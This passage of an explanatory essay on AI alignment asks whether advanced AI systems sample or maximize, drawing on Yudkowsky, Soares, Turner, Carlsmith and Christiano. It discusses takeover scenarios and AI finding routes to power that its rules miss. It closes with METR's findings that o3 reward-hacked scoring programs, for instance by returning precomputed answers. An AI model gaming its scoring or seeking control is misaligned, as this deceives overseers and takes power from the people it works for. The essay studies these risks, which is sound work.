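Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its training data, including one for "free people getting what they want". Even a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources could do a lot for humanity, but they think the hope that an AI would spend that much on people is probably an illusion.

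One reason is that the phrase can mean many things. The AI might grant any wish, so that humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for it. It might ration wishes and separate people so that they can't kill each other, and all but the most careful would ruin their own lives. It might satisfy people's desire for revenge along with their better desires, or hold them to the values of the 2020s forever. It could let humanity develop but nudge it toward the AI's own tastes. It could count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous, or move everyone into a simulation where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes, and expect that reality would be stranger.

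Most of these futures contain recognizable people, so they don't much resemble an image that maximizes a classifier's score, and many of them could go just as wrong under sampling. The list shows how many nearby concepts an AI could learn instead of the intended one, and a sampler with the wrong concept produces typical examples of the wrong thing. For example, if an AI counted nematodes as people and sampled typical cases of people getting what they want, it would mostly produce nematodes.

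Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason applies even if the AI's concept is right. They expect an AI's preferences to distort one another, as human preferences do. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

In this case, the strength of the preference does matter. Suppose people as they are score 0.95 for flourishing, and an edited version scores 0.90 but scores 0.2 higher on the AI's other preferences. If the AI multiplies the flourishing score by w and adds the rest, it prefers the edited version when 0.90w + 0.2 is more than 0.95w, or when w is less than 4. An AI would therefore edit people if it cared about them only slightly, but leave them alone if it cared mainly about them. Setting aside a fixed share of resources for people would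 prevent this only if the other preferences did not affect how the AI spent that share.

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely much on the example of an AI that has every human value except one. They say engineers who could get that close could almost surely also stop the AI before it acted. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then about to join the AI company Anthropic, quotes a comment by Yudkowsky on this change in a long 2025 essay on the book. Yudkowsky expects a different failure, in which some parts of an AI's values are roughly right on the training data, but whatever maximizes them outside that data is far from what anyone hoped for. This is the same worry as with the "faciest possible thing".

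### Planning as a draw from good plans

The critics in 2022 doubted that an advanced AI would work by computing a score for each plan and searching for the highest. One of them expected it to plan more as a diffusion planner does, by learning what realistic plans look like and drawing one that fits a goal. On that view, a plan is a sample from

P(plan | the plan leads to a good outcome),

and an image generator that draws a face on request is a reasonable small-scale model of it.

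The critic didn't think such an AI would automatically be safe, but expected it to fail differently. Asked for a picture of a happy person, a very good generator with a weak judge of outcomes would produce something like a perfectly realistic skeleton rather than a grotesque face. Similarly, its plans would be coherent but have bad results. The critic thought engineers could handle this by improving the judge along with the generator, and by testing the AI in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one. This is a more plausible account of how a sampler would fail, though a realistic bad plan, because it would work, could be worse for the people affected than an unrealistic one.

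Soares's defender objected that a planner can't reach most good futures if it stays close to the familiar. The defender thought an imperfect model of the world would make this worse, because the AI would in practice have to stick to familiar plans as well as familiar outcomes.

The objection is a good one against an AI whose task is to shape the whole future, but it has less force if the aim is modest. Someone who wants an AI to help cure a disease, or to leave existing people in peace, isn't asking for an unrecognizable world. A familiar plan can also lead to an unfamiliar world after enough steps, as ordinary research and trade have done. However, retraining the model along the way would weaken the base distribution's protection.

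### When almost nothing qualifies

Another reply to the critics is that sampling turns into optimization when the condition is rare enough. One participant in a later discussion gave the example of a video game where a player pressing buttons at random for 20 minutes has less than one chance in 10^100 of beating even the first minor boss. Someone could describe a winning series of button presses as a random draw from all the series that win, but a machine that could make that draw would have to be good at the game. Knowing that a machine samples is therefore little help in judging how capable or dangerous it is.

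The reply is right about capability, but drawing from the high-scoring plans is still not the same as finding the best one. Suppose that each extra point of score makes a plan ten times rarer. If an AI draws at random from the plans that score above 7, 90% of its draws will score between 7 and 8. A maximizer would pick the highest-scoring plan it could find. The gap closes only if somebody keeps raising the threshold, or if a few plans wrongly get enormous scores.

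Rare conditions cause a second problem, because a model learns little about events that it almost never sees. In the game example, a model could watch a million random attempts without seeing one success. The number δ from the first section shows how quickly this matters. Suppose the learned distribution gives no set of plans a probability that is wrong by more than δ, and a fraction r of its plans meet the condition. Malformed plans that the true distribution never produces can then make up at most

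δ / r

of the draws that meet the condition. With δ at one in a thousand, the limit is 0.2% when half of all plans qualify and 10% when one in a hundred does. When only one in a thousand qualifies, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. This happens even if the judge of plans makes no mistakes, because the errors are in the generative model itself.

A learned model might still do well under rare conditions. Image generators routinely combine familiar things into scenes that were in none of their training pictures, and the limit describes only the worst case. But the guarantee for sampling, that small overall errors in the model stay small in the output, weakens in proportion to how rare the requested outcome is.

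### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2022. He agrees that searching all possible plans for the one with the highest learned score would end badly, and he was about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge of plans that can withstand an equally capable AI. But he doesn't think having a value means running that search.

He imagines a mother who wants her child to take school seriously and can change the child's mind in one of two ways. She can make the child care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard, or she can make the child care about working hard. The first child has a reason to look for any plan that would get a high rating, including ways to deceive her, so her ratings would have to be right about every plan the child could imagine. The second child has no reason to choose a plan that only looks like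 hard work.

On this account, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in particular situations. Someone who values candy notices it, remembers where to get it, and makes plans that lead to it. If that person lost one of these habits, they would still like candy. Turner thinks "maximizing" such a value makes no more sense than looking for whatever makes the relevant brain cells fire fastest. That might be a strange pattern unrelated to candy, which a person who likes candy has no wish to find.

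Turner also argues that an agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid inputs that would fool it. If it wants diamonds and predicts that a line of thought would trick it into overrating a plan, it can see that following it would lead to fewer diamonds. The agent may still make mistakes. In one of Turner's examples, a researcher choosing among three projects underrates one because he was in a bad mood when he considered it. Turner thinks an agent that considers a few sensible options will make errors of about that size.

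Simple statistics support him up to a point. Suppose the plans are all equally good and the agent's errors in judging them follow a bell curve. If it picks the best-looking of three plans, it overrates its choice by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a million plans, the average rises to only 4.9. Considering more plans is therefore not very dangerous as long as the errors follow a bell curve. The danger comes from plans with errors far outside the usual range, which a search can find but an ordinary list of options rarely includes.

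However, Turner's own sketch of a planning procedure, which he describes as preliminary, shows how hard it is to avoid searching. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. A learned model then proposes five changes, and the agent accepts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. This repeats until the model can't suggest an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search, which found static that a classifier labeled as a digit, also kept whichever changes raised the score. Turner's version is protected mainly by drawing its changes from a model of sensible plans instead of from random pixels. His agent can also decide not to think about certain plans at all, which an image search can't do.

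A critic of Turner's argument pointed out that the AI decides which inputs count as fooling it. The AI may see a brilliant, unconventional solution in what a programmer would call an exploit. If the AI's concept of a flourishing person includes the degenerate item, the AI won't discover a mistake by reflecting on that item. Commercial pressure also favors building AI systems that find unconventional solutions.

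Human behavior supports both sides. Most parents wouldn't trade their child for a doll designed to look even more appealing, because they know the doll isn't their child. But people also eat ice cream, which is sweeter and fattier than anything their ancestors ate, and few feel tricked by it. Carlsmith mentions ice cream as one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of new technology revealing what a creature's preferences really respond to. Whether an AI treated the degenerate item like the doll or like the ice cream would depend on what it had learned to care about, and we can't tell that in advance from Turner's argument.

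### A filter instead of a target

Carlsmith accepts the fragility argument for an AI that optimizes extremely hard for its values about the long-term future. He grants that if those values are slightly wrong, the result is roughly worthless by human standards. He thinks engineers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, because this approach can tolerate larger errors.

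He mainly compares recognizing cats in unusual photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can recognize cats well enough for practical purposes even if the image it scores highest looks nothing like a cat. He thinks following a rule such as honesty is more like recognizing cats. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Two people can disagree about what counts as lying in far-fetched cases and still both be trustworthy in nearly all real ones.

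Carlsmith also considers how to test what an AI's maximum looks like. An image generator asked in words for the maximally cat-like image returns quite a reasonable cat. He leans toward searching a network's inputs with gradients instead, since people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either, but he finds the matter unclear. The generator's image is a sample given an unusual prompt, so it shows how the model responds to the word "maximally" but not which image would score highest.

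A search for the best plan that passes a filter can still find the filter's mistakes. Suppose one in a million of the plans that pass is a harmful one the filter missed, and harmful plans make the most money. If the AI picks the most profitable of a million passed plans, it has about a 63% chance of choosing a harmful one. Carlsmith discusses a form of this problem, in which an AI that can't use one route to power finds the nearest route that its rules don't cover. He considers this one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach, along with giving the rules the right weight. He hopes that limiting what the AI is able to do will leave fewer such routes.

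His proposal makes a weak preference for human flourishing less important, because an AI that refuses to take control never gets to rearrange the world around its concept of a person. It doesn't show that such a preference would be enough, and because it relies on the AI refusing control, it gives little reason for optimism about an AI that has already taken control.

### People who already exist

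The budget example assumes that the AI wants there to be flourishing people and doesn't mind which ones. Many human attachments are to particular people. Someone who wants their grandmother to be well won't accept a different woman who scores higher as a grandmother. If an AI had even a slight wish for the people now alive to get what they want, the degenerate item would score zero, however few resources it took to make, because it isn't one of those people.

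Christiano argued for taking this possibility seriously in two exchanges with Soares. He said people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, which is different from wanting the world to contain excellent cow-shaped objects. In the discussion under Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that a powerful AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for sparing people could outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that people spend far more on aims such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honoring gods they don't believe in.

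Soares's essay is mainly about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, but he also says that for humans to survive an AI that isn't, it would have to enjoy having them around more than whatever puppets it could build from the same atoms. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In reply to Christiano, he said an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something kind of like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI builds an optimized facsimile of them.

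A preference about particular people rules out the facsimile but still leaves "what they want" open to interpretation. In the second exchange, Soares argued that people's wishes aren't fully consistent, so an AI could satisfy them one at a time, with the person's agreement at every step, and end somewhere the person would have rejected at the start. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply giving it what it asked for.

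Christiano answered that when creatures dislike the way you are helping them, you try something else. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human interests to avoid doing things people considered as bad as death, because they could tell it. Another participant added that someone who was afraid of harming the aliens could leave them alone. This seems the best answer to the list of ways a wish can go wrong. Nearly all of them require the AI to do a great deal to people, and an AI that cared about these particular people could ask them first. It would still have to want their honest answer, not just a "yes" it could persuade them to give.

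Another objection was that caring about existing people might not survive careful thought. Modern people spend almost nothing on the sky gods their ancestors worshipped, and don't feel they have betrayed a value, because the idea of such gods no longer seems to refer to anything. An AI that understood the world much better than people do might decide that "existing", "people" or "want" doesn't refer to anything either. Christiano doubted that people would give up 99% of their kindness toward existing creatures after reflection, and saw no strong reason to be confident that an AI would.

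Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans around and alter them to suit itself, instead of killing them. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, mostly for reasons unrelated to strange maxima, such as wars between AI systems or violence during the takeover.

### Imitating people or seeking a score

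Whether a real AI samples or maximizes depends partly on its training. A language model trained only to predict text that people wrote is a generative model of human writing. It is still roughly a sampler if reinforcement learning then only makes the better human-like answers more common, but it is closer to a maximizer if reinforcement learning teaches it to look for whatever raises the score.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how far this training moves a model by comparing language models before and after reinforcement learning. They used problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They gave each model many tries per problem and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded.

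The trained models did better with a single try, but with enough tries the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In one training run, the single-try success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries fell. The trained models' answers were also already fairly probable under the base models. These results are what we would expect from a tilted distribution, since training mostly made good answers more common and lost some of the rare ones.

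The base distribution limits what a short training run can reach, but a long run can move well beyond it. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps and periodically replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the current one, as GARDO does. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt.

These two studies measured correct answers, so they don't show what a model does when it can get a high score without doing the task. METR, an organization that tests AI models, studied this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave two sets of programming and research tasks to OpenAI's o3, a model with extensive reinforcement learning. METR found o3 trying to get a high score by cheating in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on the first set but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on the second. METR thinks the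 main reason for the gap is that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. METR asked o3 ten times whether behavior like this fitted the user's intentions, and it said no every time.

This is hard to explain as imitation, since few engineers would cheat so often on a task for a client. It also fits the worry that an AI can know what people want and still pursue the score. But METR couldn't compare o3 with a version from before its reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't prove that this training caused the cheating. The tasks also included an instruction to get a good score, and o3 may have taken it too literally without having a lasting desire for high scores. The very low rate on the second set suggests that o3 mostly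 exploited scoring programs it could already see, and made much less effort to find others.
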